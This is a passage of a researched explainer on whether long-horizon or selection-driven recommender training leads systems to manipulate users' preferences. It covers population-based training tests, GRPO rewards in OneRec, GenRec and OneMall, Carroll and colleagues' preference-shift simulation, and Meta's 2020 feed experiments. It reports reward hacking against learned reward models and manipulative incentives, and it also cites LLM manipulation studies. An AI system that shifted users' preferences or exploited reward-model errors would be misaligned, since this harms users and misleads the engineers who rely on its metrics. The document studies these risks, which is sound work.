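The researchers first built two simple "unit tests", in which a learner fails if it gives up immediate performance to make later steps easier. In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best immediate prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later.

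In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return only if γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it corresponds to changing a user now to get more clicks later.

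Learners without an outer loop of selection almost always passed both tests. Learners with population-based training often failed, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. One of the two mechanisms Krueger and colleagues found is that selection can act over a longer period than each learner's own training. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over several steps, agents again learned to cooperate, but they did not when the outer loop maximised reward over only one step.

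Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected on a single step's reward, because an agent's current behaviour is correlated with its past behaviour. A steady cooperator earns 0 at every step and a steady defector earns −0.5, so selection copies the cooperator, even though it would have earned more at that step by defecting. The same correlation can make a single learner wrongly favour cooperation. Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although only from starting conditions that the researchers chose to bring out the effect.

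The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates moves on before the benefit arrives, and the next agent receives it, so cooperating gives an agent little advantage in selection. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

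### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then tried population-based training on a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. They used ordinary supervised learning to train a small neural network to predict which type of article a user would click. Putting an article type at the top of the page increased the user's interest in it. User types that liked the top articles also became a larger share of the audience. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning to predict clicks better, by changing users' interests, or by attracting users who were easier to predict.

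The experiment consisted of 20 trials with selection and 20 without, each using 20 copies of the network. Selection took place every ten steps and was based on accuracy. It made the networks accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

A recommender might shift its users more just because it predicts better, so the researchers also compared equally accurate networks. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused larger shifts, while at low accuracy they caused smaller ones. This suggests that selection favoured influence only among networks that were already fairly accurate.

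Context swapping had no significant effect on the shifts when combined with selection, and without selection it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable for this setting because the audiences in the copies diverge, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

The shifts are built into the simulation, so it cannot show how large such shifts are in reality. It does show that changing how developers select models can enlarge the shifts, even when the measure of performance stays the same and no model plans ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that population-based training with simple networks does not represent current deep reinforcement-learning recommenders. Population-based training also gives the outer loop unusual power, because it copies the winning networks' learned parameters as well as their settings many times in one training run.

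### Selection through A/B tests

Companies run a slower version of this outer loop. *Optimizing things* (2014), written by an engineer, describes judging A/B tests by measures such as daily active users and whether people return on the second day. Pinterest tested its supervised rankers partly by their effect on the number of active users.

Suppose engineers run an A/B test on two click predictors, both with γ = 0, that differ in one setting. By chance, one of them shows more videos that make people want to come back. Its training did not reward this, but the test measures weekly retention, so the company keeps that version and builds the next one on it. After many such tests, the recommender reflects what raised weekly retention, whatever its γ. In the earlier example of topics A and B, any test longer than five steps would favour a version that happened to show only topic B.

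*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues, citing Krueger and colleagues, that repeatedly training and tuning supervised systems on short-term metrics might create pressure towards the long-term manipulative strategies that raise profits most. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also warns that it is not always obvious whether a system is truly myopic.

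Most A/B tests also lack the protection of context swapping. People usually stay in the same test group, so a version that changes its users keeps the benefit of that change. Reassigning users to a random version every day would spread the benefit across all versions, but would also hide the lasting value of good recommendations.

A/B tests are a weak form of optimisation, though. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a LessWrong post about chatbots, compares them to evolution, since only updates that improve retention survive. But it says that each test yields only one bit of information, whether to launch, and that such testing probably hasn't done much to shape chatbots so far. A recommender's training, by contrast, can use billions of recorded responses. A/B tests can also be systematically biased. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025)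 reports that they often favour the existing system, which has most of the traffic, over the challenger.

Selection acts only on the versions that engineers propose. It could plausibly favour a general tilt towards habit-forming content, but it is much less likely to produce a multi-step plan like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Versions that people return to because they are better would also survive, so selection does not favour only harmful influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise selection for influence as a possibility and do not show that it has happened on any platform.

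### Whether side effects are easier to correct

Critics of long horizons can accept all this and still think that planned influence is worse. A myopic recommender changes people only through items chosen for their immediate reward. One that plans ahead can also show people things they dislike, if that raises later reward. This argument fits the Optimal Oracle's lead over the myopic Oracle, and the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues in which a myopic recommender shifted preferences less than a reinforcement-learning one. *MONA* (2025) makes the related point that training with myopic optimisation limits the planning an agent learns.

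The critics also expect side effects to be easier to notice and correct. Clickbait and angry posts can be recognized individually, and platforms have explicitly ranked both lower. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect influence spread over many recommendations to be harder to detect and measure.

The feedback loop also has fairly simple remedies, at least in simulations. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues found that interests stopped running to extremes under UCB when the supply of new items kept growing, even at a slowing rate. Thompson sampling needed steady growth to have the same effect. Under both oracles, including the myopic one, interests still ran to extremes at every growth rate they tried, so fresh content is not enough unless the recommender explores it. Chaney and colleagues found in preliminary work that reweighting the training data could make users less alike and increase the value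 they got from their choices.

Correcting a real platform may be much harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that engineers have very little control over the effects of their systems, because those effects emerge from the interaction of people and algorithms. In 2018 Facebook began favouring "meaningful social interactions" to show more posts from friends and family. By 2019 it had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and divisive posts were gaining reach. These effects were hard to undo even though they did not require a model to plan them.

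### What each side predicts if only γ rises

The two sides predict different results from an experiment that raises γ and holds everything else fixed, including the reward, the available training data, the retraining schedule and the rule for choosing which version to keep.

| | If long horizons are the main cause | If feedback loops and selection are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Preference shifts at γ = 0 | Small, or easy to reduce | Already large |
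| Effect of raising γ | Shifts grow, mainly towards preferences that bring more reward | Shifts change little |
| Recommendations that lose clicks now | More common when they make users more rewarding later | No more common |
| Most effective change | Shortening the horizon | More exploration, different retraining or a different test for launching models |

The answer could lie between these columns and could differ between platforms. The rule for choosing versions needs particular care because, if engineers tuned the γ = 0 recommender by weekly retention before the experiment, it may already have some of the influence they hope to measure by raising γ.

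Finding no effect would not be conclusive either. In a similar comparison on language models, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found no significant increase in harmful behaviour when training used a horizon longer than one or two steps. But training over those longer horizons was unstable, which the researchers took as a sign that their method did not optimise well enough. They expect any manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve. In a recommender, stable preferences at a high γ would be evidence against the critics only if the system had also achieved a higher long-term return, which would show that it had learned to use the longer horizon.

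## What reinforcement learning optimises in generative recommenders

How much the dispute over γ matters in practice depends on how far into the future deployed systems optimise. The newest large systems are generative recommenders, and several companies have published the rewards they use to train them. In the main systems from 2025 and 2026, the reward covers a user's response to a single recommendation. Some companies also report higher retention, but they measured it in live tests and did not train on it.

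### How a video becomes three tokens

A conventional recommender scores a list of candidate items and picks the best. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with generative recommendation, in which a model produces the recommended item directly. The best-documented example is OneRec, which Kuaishou described in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). OneRec uses a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, for both retrieval and ranking.

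Kuaishou has billions of videos, too many for each to have its own token. OneRec instead gives each video three codes:

1. A neural network turns the video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and a few frames into vectors. Training brings videos that appeal to the same users closer together.
2. An algorithm sorts the vectors into clusters, for example 8,192 of them. The number of the video's cluster is its first code.
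3. The algorithm subtracts the centre of each cluster from the vectors in it and clusters the remainders, which gives the second code. Repeating this gives the third.

The codes run from coarse to fine, so similar videos tend to share the first one. With 8,192 clusters at each level, about 550 billion combinations are possible, and most match no video.

The model reads a user's history, including the 20 latest videos, 256 that the user engaged with strongly, and a compressed record of up to 100,000 videos. It generates the three codes of a video, one after another. In the first phase of training, it learns to predict the codes of videos that users saw. Kuaishou's older recommender chose those videos, so the model mostly learns to imitate that recommender. Kuaishou added reinforcement learning to overcome the older system's limits.

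### Group-relative policy optimisation, step by step

Most of these systems use *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a method that AI developers first applied to language models, or a variant of it. It has four steps:

1. For one user history, a recent copy of the model generates a group of items.
2. A reward function scores each item.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the item's *advantage*.
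4. Training makes the codes of items with a positive advantage more probable, and the codes of items with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model generates four videos for one user. Their mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25.

| Video | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Football | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Comedy | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
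| News | 0.15 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

Training raises the probability of the cooking video a lot and that of the football video a little. It lowers the comedy video's probability, even though its reward is positive, because that reward is below the group's average. Adding 0.1 to all four rewards would not change these updates.

The update also has a brake. Let A be the advantage, and let w be a code's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the copy generated it. GRPO maximises the average of

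min(w × A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A)

where the clip function keeps w between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, a code from the cooking video gets no further push from this group once it has become 20% more probable.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* that clipping fails to limit the updates for some items with a negative advantage. Suppose a code from the news video had a probability of 0.1% when the copy generated it, and other updates have since raised this to 5%. Then w is 50, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the downward push is 50 times its normal strength. A few such cases can dominate training. OneRec avoids this by capping w slightly above 1+ε. Zheng and colleagues propose a different objective, whose updates stay bounded and shrink as the model becomes more certain. On public benchmarks, it trained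 more stably than the alternatives, with competitive accuracy.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when a reward model barely distinguishes between items, because GRPO then amplifies differences that may be only noise. If the four rewards had been 0.507, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.493, the advantages would have been the same as in the table.

How far ahead a system optimises depends on its reward, not on any of these steps. The algorithm works the same way whether the reward is the chance of a click in the next few seconds or the number of visits over the next month.

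### What OneRec rewards

OneRec's main reward, the P-Score, comes from a neural network that predicts how a user will respond to a video. Separate parts of the network predict clicks, likes, long views and other responses, and a final part combines them into one score. Engineers decide how much each response counts when they train that score. During reinforcement learning, OneRec generates 512 video recommendations for each user in a random 1% sample and compares the videos' P-Scores.

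The responses named in the report all concern the video itself. A video gets no credit for what the user watches next or for a visit the following day.

OneRec also has two smaller rewards. After reinforcement learning on the P-Score alone, more than half of the generated codes matched no video, so Kuaishou added a reward for codes that do, which raised their share to 95%. Engineers also scale down the P-Score of videos from viral content farms when such videos exceed a set share of recommendations. This cut their exposure by 9.59% while watch time held steady.

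The choice of reward matters even over a single step. In one experiment, Kuaishou rewarded only the predicted probability that the user would view the video, and generated 32 candidates per request. Reinforcement learning raised time in the app from 0.10% below the older recommender's level to 0.39% above it, but lowered the number of videos watched from 4.18% below that recommender's level to 9.87% below. With the P-Score as the reward, both measures rose. In the main app, time increased by 0.26% and videos watched by 0.17%, compared with OneRec without that reward.

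In a one-week live test against the older recommender, OneRec raised time in the app by 0.54% in Kuaishou and 1.24% in its sister app, Kuaishou Lite. Much of this gain came from an extra step at serving time, in which a reward model used predicted user responses to choose among the videos OneRec had generated. Without that step, the generator roughly matched the older system, at +0.01% and +0.06%, even though it had already been tuned with reinforcement learning.

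The full system also raised LT7 (7-day lifetime), a measure of continued use, by 0.05% and 0.08%. Kuaishou considers a change of 0.01% statistically significant. The test measured LT7 as an outcome, but the P-Score did not include it.

### Learning from what people actually watched

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives two reasons for relying less on a reward model. Generating and scoring extra videos takes a lot of computation, so OneRec did it for only 1% of users, and the generator may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. OneRec-V2 therefore introduced a reward based on how long people actually played each video.

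Longer videos get more playing time, so the system compares each play with the same user's earlier plays of videos of similar length. If someone watches a one-minute video for 45 seconds, and 90% of their earlier plays of such videos lasted 45 seconds or less, the play scores 0.9. The top-scoring quarter of plays in each training batch get an advantage of +1, videos the user marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

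Kuaishou chose playing time partly because it correlates closely with time in the app and LT7. That makes it a proxy for retention, but the reward still doesn't count anything that happens after the video.

A live test in the main app compared this reward with the reward model:

| Reward used in training | Time in app | Comments | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.269% | +15.5% | +12.0% |
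| Observed feedback | +0.299% | +0.9% | +0.8% |

The horizon was one video in both cases, yet people's behaviour differed greatly. An experiment that varied γ would therefore have to hold the reward fixed.

The effect of the new reward also depended on the source of the training data. When a smaller version of the model learned only from videos that the older recommender had shown, the new reward reduced the number of videos watched by 0.9%. When training also included OneRec's own recommendations, that number rose by 0.7%. Kuaishou cannot recover the original probabilities for videos from the older recommender, so it sets their importance weight to 1, which means it makes no correction like YouTube's.

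OneRec-V2 increased time spent in the two apps by 0.467% and 0.741% over the first version, though those figures also include the effect of a new architecture.

Observed feedback comes from real users, so shifts in their preferences can affect later rewards. If recommendations gradually make someone fonder of comedy, comedy videos will earn more +1s, and the model will show more of them. But the credit goes to the comedy video now playing, not to the earlier ones that built up the taste. This is the accidental feedback loop of the third view, and the model gets no reward for planning it. Scoring playing time against each person's own history also limits the loop somewhat. If someone starts to watch everything for longer, their history soon includes these longer plays, and the same playing time earns a lower score.

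### Rankers and watch time as rewards in 2026

*OneMall* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the live ranker from Kuaishou's shopping service as its reward model. The reward for an item is the predicted probability of a click, plus 30 times the predicted probability of a click followed by a purchase, plus a predicted revenue score. For a 2% sample of the training data, the system generates 768 candidates per request and applies GRPO.

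Among the top ten candidates, this raised the average reward from 0.249 to 0.261. An alternative method, which learns from pairs of better and worse items, reached 0.254. These scores come from the same ranker that supplied the reward in training, so they show that training worked as intended, but not that customers were better served. In live tests, OneMall raised total sales by 14.7% for product listings, 10.3% for short videos and 4.9% for live streams. Zhang and colleagues do not separate the contribution of reinforcement learning from that of the new codes and architecture.

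The Chinese retailer JD does report that contribution for its *GenRec*, which is unrelated to Netflix's ranker of the same name. JD's system generates one item at a time during reinforcement learning, and a preference model scores each item from 0 to 1. An item that the user clicked or bought receives the highest reward in its group. In the four-video example, a click on the comedy video would raise its reward from 0.45 to 0.85 and turn its advantage from negative to positive.

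In a month-long live test, GenRec increased clicks by 9.5% and transactions by 8.7%. A version without reinforcement learning increased them by 8.5% and 7.3%, so most of the improvement came from the generative model and its supervised training.

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender used in Kuaishou's short-video service in Brazil. It has one general decoder, the part of the model that generates codes, and other decoders that specialise in watch time, shares and new content. Only the watch-time decoder uses reinforcement learning. Its reward is the watch time of one video minus the user's average over recent videos, divided by the standard deviation. This resembles GRPO's advantage, but the comparison is with the user's own history instead of a group of generated items.

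In a seven-day live test comparing this design with a single-decoder OneRec, time in the app rose by 0.37%, and the number of users who came back after one, three and seven days rose by 0.12%, 0.15% and 0.19%. Return visits rose even though no decoder had them as its training target.

### When a higher score stops helping

A reward model only estimates what users will do, and a generator can learn to produce items that the model scores too highly. This is one form of *reward hacking*. The first OneRec report describes a mild case. When the generator trained on its own latest outputs instead of those of a fixed earlier copy, the predicted reward rose by 5.6%, but the gain in app time over the older recommender hardly changed, going from 1.51% to 1.56%.

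JD's preference model gave some reward to items that had valid codes but were irrelevant to the user. GenRec therefore sets the reward to zero when an item's relevance falls below a threshold. Without this check, reinforcement learning slightly raised the top item's preference score, from 0.103 to 0.107, but the share of test cases in which the 50 generated items included one the user had chosen fell from 71.9% to 70.2%.

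Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, tested how much the generator could learn from JD's production ranker. They took lists of candidates that included the item the user chose, and compared that item's position in the generator's ordering and in the ranker's. With 50 candidates, the ranker placed the item only half a place higher on average, at 15.3 instead of 15.8, and with 128 candidates it placed the item 0.3 places lower.

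The ranker was much more useful in hard cases, where the generator had placed the chosen item outside its top third. With 50 candidates, it improved the item's average position in these cases from 30.1 to 18.7. Part of that improvement is a selection effect, since even a random ordering would put the item at about 25 on average. The rest suggests that the ranker has learned something the generator has not.

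Xu and colleagues therefore apply GRPO only when the generator ranks the chosen item low and the ranker places it clearly above irrelevant items. They use supervised learning in all other cases. In a live test, this raised item page views by 0.43%. They conclude that the main difficulty is knowing when to trust a reward, not designing a stronger one.

This kind of reward hacking differs from the manipulation that critics of long horizons fear. A fixed reward model scores each item given a user's recorded history, so the generator cannot raise its reward by changing the user. It can do so only by producing items that the model rightly scores highly or items that the model overrates. Some of these errors may still harm users, for instance if the model overrates clickbait.

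### Do these systems optimise long-term reward?

Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec aligns with a ranker and does not optimise long-term reward, and they say the same of OxygenREC, another deployed generative recommender. They take a similar view of OneRec-Think, a version of OneRec that reasons in text, whose reinforcement learning mostly steers the reasoning towards predicting the next interaction. They are promoting their own alternative, but the published rewards support their main point.

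Their description of the reward fits some systems better than others. OneMall takes its reward from the live ranker. OneRec's P-Score and JD's preference model are separate networks that do much the same job as a ranker. OneRec-V2 and Multi-Decoder OneRec can learn from observed watch time, so they are not only reproducing a ranker's scores. This does not lengthen their horizon, because the watch time is for a single video.

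GRPO, as these systems use it, maximises the average of R(x, o), where x is a user's history, o is the generated output and R is the reward. Each history comes from the logs, so the model's output has no influence on which history comes next in training. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, with a horizon of one step.

OneRec makes three choices in a row, one for each code. But the user sees nothing until all three are complete, so the user's state cannot change between them.

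Generating a whole list for a single reward is also a one-step problem, however long the list is, because the system makes one decision and collects one reward. If the reward is the total watch time of ten videos, an opening video that puts the viewer in a good mood can get credit for raising the watch time of the other nine, but the reward leaves out anything the viewer does after the tenth.

*SWIM* (Pu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a list evaluator at Kuaishou that learns from whole sessions but counts rewards only up to the end of a list. It estimates the list's value by weighting each video's reward by the probability that the user gets that far. For example, if three videos are worth 1 each, and the user continues with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.8 after the second, the list is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.62.

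The evaluator also learns to predict whether users go on to the next list, but the score used to choose between lists omits this prediction. Two lists worth 2.62 each therefore tie, even if 90% of the remaining viewers continue after the first and only 50% after the second. Adding the expected value of the rest of the session, weighted by the chance of reaching the next list, would break the tie and extend the horizon to the end of the session.

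### How a delayed label would lengthen the horizon

A one-step algorithm can still have a long horizon if its reward depends on what the user does later. Suppose the reward in the four-video example also included five times the probability that the user returns within a week. Suppose also that this probability is 70% after the comedy video and 60% after each of the others, a much larger gap than one video would plausibly cause.

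| Video | Immediate reward | Reward with return visits | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.72 |
| Football | 0.55 | 3.55 | −0.24 |
| Comedy | 0.45 | 3.95 | 1.04 |
| News | 0.15 | 3.15 | −1.53 |

GRPO now increases the comedy video's probability the most. The algorithm is unchanged and each training example still contains one decision, but the reward now includes that decision's consequences over a week. This also brings back the incentive to influence users.

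Such a label would measure outcomes under the recommender running that week, so the model would improve one recommendation at a time, as Spotify's podcast system does. It would also be a very noisy reward for a single video.

Companies already have most of what they would need to give a generative recommender a longer horizon. Pinterest's delayed labels, which Wang and colleagues have deployed on several parts of the service, could serve as rewards for the model. So could Netflix's estimates of how each kind of engagement relates to later outcomes. Companies could lengthen the horizon by changing the model's reward, and users would have no way to notice the change.

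### Retention as a result and retention as a reward

Reports on generative recommenders often mention better retention, but that doesn't show that the systems were trained to optimise long-term value. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries on the home page of the Chinese shopping app Taobao. Its daily reinforcement learning uses rewards based on click-through rate. In a 30-day live test of the whole system, seven-day retention rose by 3.73%, a far larger increase than Kuaishou reported. People may have returned more just because the suggestions were more useful.

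*HGenPush* (2026) reports a similar result for Kuaishou's push notifications. The first version of its generator raised daily users by 0.126%. A later addition used people's viewing behaviour to bring the generator closer to the ranker that follows it, and raised viewing time for videos opened from notifications by 0.43%. Daily users were again an outcome the developers measured.

By contrast, the reinforcement-learning system that Kuaishou described in 2023 trained directly on the time until a user's next session. Its effective horizon was 20 sessions, much longer than that of the company's newer generators.

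Measuring retention can still matter for influence, because companies use it to choose which versions to launch. But they choose among only a handful of versions at a time, whereas a retention reward would apply to every training example.

The published rewards also cover only part of each service. In the Brazilian test, generated candidates accounted for 57% of what people saw, and they first passed through separate ranking stages, which could have longer horizons. In the systems these papers cover, the reinforcement-learning stage has a horizon of one recommendation. This evidence comes from the companies' own papers, mostly from Kuaishou and JD, and does not establish what other platforms do.

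| System | Reward in reinforcement learning | Horizon | Result in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec | Predicted responses to a video | One video | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24% |
| OneRec-V2 | Playing time compared with the user's own history, and dislikes | One video | Time in app +0.467% and +0.741% over OneRec |
| OneMall | Ranker's predictions of clicks, purchases and revenue | One item | Sales +4.9% to +14.7% |
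| JD's GenRec | Predicted preference, with the top reward for items clicked or bought | One item | Clicks +9.5%, transactions +8.7% |
| Multi-Decoder OneRec | Watch time compared with the user's own history | One video | Time in app +0.37%, users returning after seven days +0.19% |
| AIGQ | Click-through rate | Current suggestions | Seven-day retention +3.73% |

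## Does a longer horizon shift preferences more?

The simplest test is to raise γ alone and measure how users' tastes change. Carroll and colleagues did this in 2022 with simulated users, training one algorithm to maximise engagement with γ = 0 and again with γ = 0.99. By one of their measures, the longer horizon moved users about twice as far from their original tastes. However, they had designed the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would increase engagement, and a real feed may not change people enough for this to work. Randomised studies on Facebook, Instagram, X and an imitation of YouTube give some idea of how much feeds change people, though none of them varied the horizon.

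### Tastes on a circle

In the simulation, every taste and every item is a direction on a circle. If the items were music genres, similar genres would be next to each other. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the user's taste and the item, so it is 1 when they match, 0.5 when they are 60° apart, 0 at 90° and −1 when they are opposite. All the users start with tastes near 130°.

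At each step the recommender picks one of six feeds, each weighted towards a different part of the circle, and the user chooses an item from it. The probability of choosing item x is proportional to

(share of x in the feed) × exp(β × engagement with x)

where β sets how consistently users choose what they like. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's current taste, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Suppose half of a feed matches the user's taste and the other half lies at right angles to it. A user at 80° picks a matching item 73% of the time, and a user at 270° does so 98% of the time. The same kind of feed therefore earns about a third more engagement from the user at 270°, which gives a recommender a reason to move people there.

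In this model, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from economics, users expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to drift towards tastes that such feeds would satisfy. Moving someone to 270° lowers engagement at first, though, because a user whose taste is still at 130° gets an engagement of −0.77 from an item at 270°.

### Inferring tastes from logged choices

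A real platform can't observe tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also tested whether it could infer them. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each. In half, an older recommender had shown a randomly chosen feed that concentrated on one part of the circle. In the other half, it had shown an even mix of everything 80% of the time. They trained a small transformer on 7,500 histories and kept the other 2,500 to check it.

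The transformer uses a user's past feeds and choices to produce a probability distribution over the user's current taste. The choice formula above combines this distribution with the next feed to give the probability that the user chooses each item. Training compares these probabilities with the item the user chose, so the transformer learns how tastes change without data on the tastes themselves.

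To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers simulate a user's choice, add it to the history, let the new recommender pick the next feed, and repeat. For users whose tastes may already have changed under earlier recommenders, a variant of the method first estimates their original tastes from later choices, then simulates what would have happened under a different recommender.

The predictions were almost as accurate as exact calculations using the true rules of taste change, even when the assumed values of β were somewhat wrong. Predictions of what would have happened under a different recommender were somewhat less accurate.

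### Safe shifts

Measuring a preference shift doesn't settle whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad shifts and instead name a few *safe shifts*, which they are fairly willing to trust. They then flag any recommender whose effects differ greatly from these. They use two versions:

- *Initial preferences*: the user's taste stays as it was at the start.
- *Natural preferences*: the user's taste changes as it would have done under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender at all.

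The comparison between a recommender and a safe shift gives each item the user chose two scores, one based on the user's actual taste at the time and one based on the safe taste. Suppose a recommender has moved someone's taste from 130° to 270°, and the person then chooses an item at 270°. The item scores 1 by their current taste but −0.77 by their initial taste, which serves as the safe taste here. The gap of 1.77 measures how far the recommender has moved this person from what would have suited them at the start.

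The *combined score* adds three totals: engagement based on current tastes, how well the chosen items fit initial tastes, and how well they fit natural tastes. Carroll and colleagues consider it a better proxy for value than engagement alone.

They also use the same three terms, weighted equally, as a training objective. They call this a penalty because it lowers a recommender's reward when the chosen items would not have suited the user under a safe shift.

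### What the longer horizon changed

The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated users, for recommenders trained and scored with full access to the simulation.

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with initial tastes | Fit with natural tastes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
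| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31% and lowered the combined score by 35%. The gap between engagement and fit with initial tastes grew from 3.72 to 7.57. Under random recommendations, users mostly drifted towards the nearer predictable spot, at 80°. The long-horizon recommender drove them towards the other spot and concentrated them there.

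Critics of long horizons predict this result, and the comparison is clean because the myopic recommender used the same training method with γ set to 0. But the myopic recommender also pushed users in the same direction, with a gap of 3.72, about half as large as the long-horizon one. A platform that shortened the horizon would therefore still have considerable influence on users' preferences to address.

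The ranking by combined score depends on the weight given to the safe shifts. The long-horizon recommender would score higher than the myopic one if fit with initial tastes and fit with natural tastes each had less than about a third of the weight of engagement. Someone who thinks only people's current tastes matter would reject the combined score.

With the penalty, the effect of the horizon reverses, and the long-horizon recommender fits users' initial and natural tastes better than the myopic one. Planning ahead seems to help a recommender do better on its objective, whether that means changing users' preferences or preserving them.

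### Problems with the penalty

The penalised long-horizon system has by far the best combined score, but it was trained to maximise that score, while the other long-horizon system was trained on only one of its three terms. The gap between their scores shows that training on the penalty worked, but it isn't independent evidence that users were better off.

The penalty also reduces engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call a "slight expense". The plain myopic recommender scores 5.71, so a platform that adopted both the longer horizon and the penalty would have less engagement than if it had adopted neither. The penalised myopic recommender looks like a better choice, since it beats the plain myopic one in every column. However, Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, because it pursues a good score at each step without accounting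 for later effects.

Another problem, visible in the last row, is that the items users chose under the penalised long-horizon system fitted their initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). On a real platform, such a system might keep recommending rock to someone who had come to love jazz through a friend. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that tries to hold tastes still, which is one reason they include natural preferences. But random recommendations reflect the catalogue they come from, so if most of it is clickbait, the "natural" shift may be towards clickbait.

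A platform would also have to rely on a learned model of its users, both to train the recommender and to score it. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon systems this way, the learned model ranked them correctly but was far too kind to the one without the penalty:

| Long-horizon recommender trained on the learned model | True combined score | Score estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|
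| Without penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The error for the unpenalised system is 3.81, larger than the 3.36 difference between the myopic and long-horizon recommenders in the main experiment. A platform with a model this inaccurate could probably detect a large improvement from the penalty, but might not be able to tell which of two horizons shifts preferences more.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the most important limitation, which is that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences. In the simulation, one taste earns more engagement, feeds can move users towards it, and the algorithm gets enough practice to discover this. Users also have to pick something at every step and can't leave. The experiment shows what a longer horizon does when all these conditions hold, but not how often they hold on real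 platforms.

### Turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

A real recommender can exploit preference shifts only if feeds change people. The largest set of experiments on this took place during the 2020 US election, when academics and Meta researchers changed the feeds of consenting users. The researchers measured political attitudes, which differ from tastes in videos or music, but concern about harmful influence has centred on politics.

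Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% on Facebook and uncivil posts fell by 43%. People spent much less time on the two platforms. Yet the chronological feed did not significantly change their political knowledge, their polarisation over issues or their *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

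One reason may be that algorithms still influenced what they saw. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that people with chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. They also still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed. The experiment covered 23,377 people and lasted three months. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw.

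None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all of them. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and a shift of 0.03 would move them to about the 51st.

In the same experiment, treated users saw fewer like-minded posts but became more likely to respond to each one, and slightly less likely to respond to each post from the other side. Three months of a more mixed feed apparently did not make them like mixed feeds more. The comparison is rough because the posts that still reached the treated group may have differed from those the control group saw.

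Another part of the project removed political ads for six weeks from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

### Twenty minutes on an imitation of YouTube

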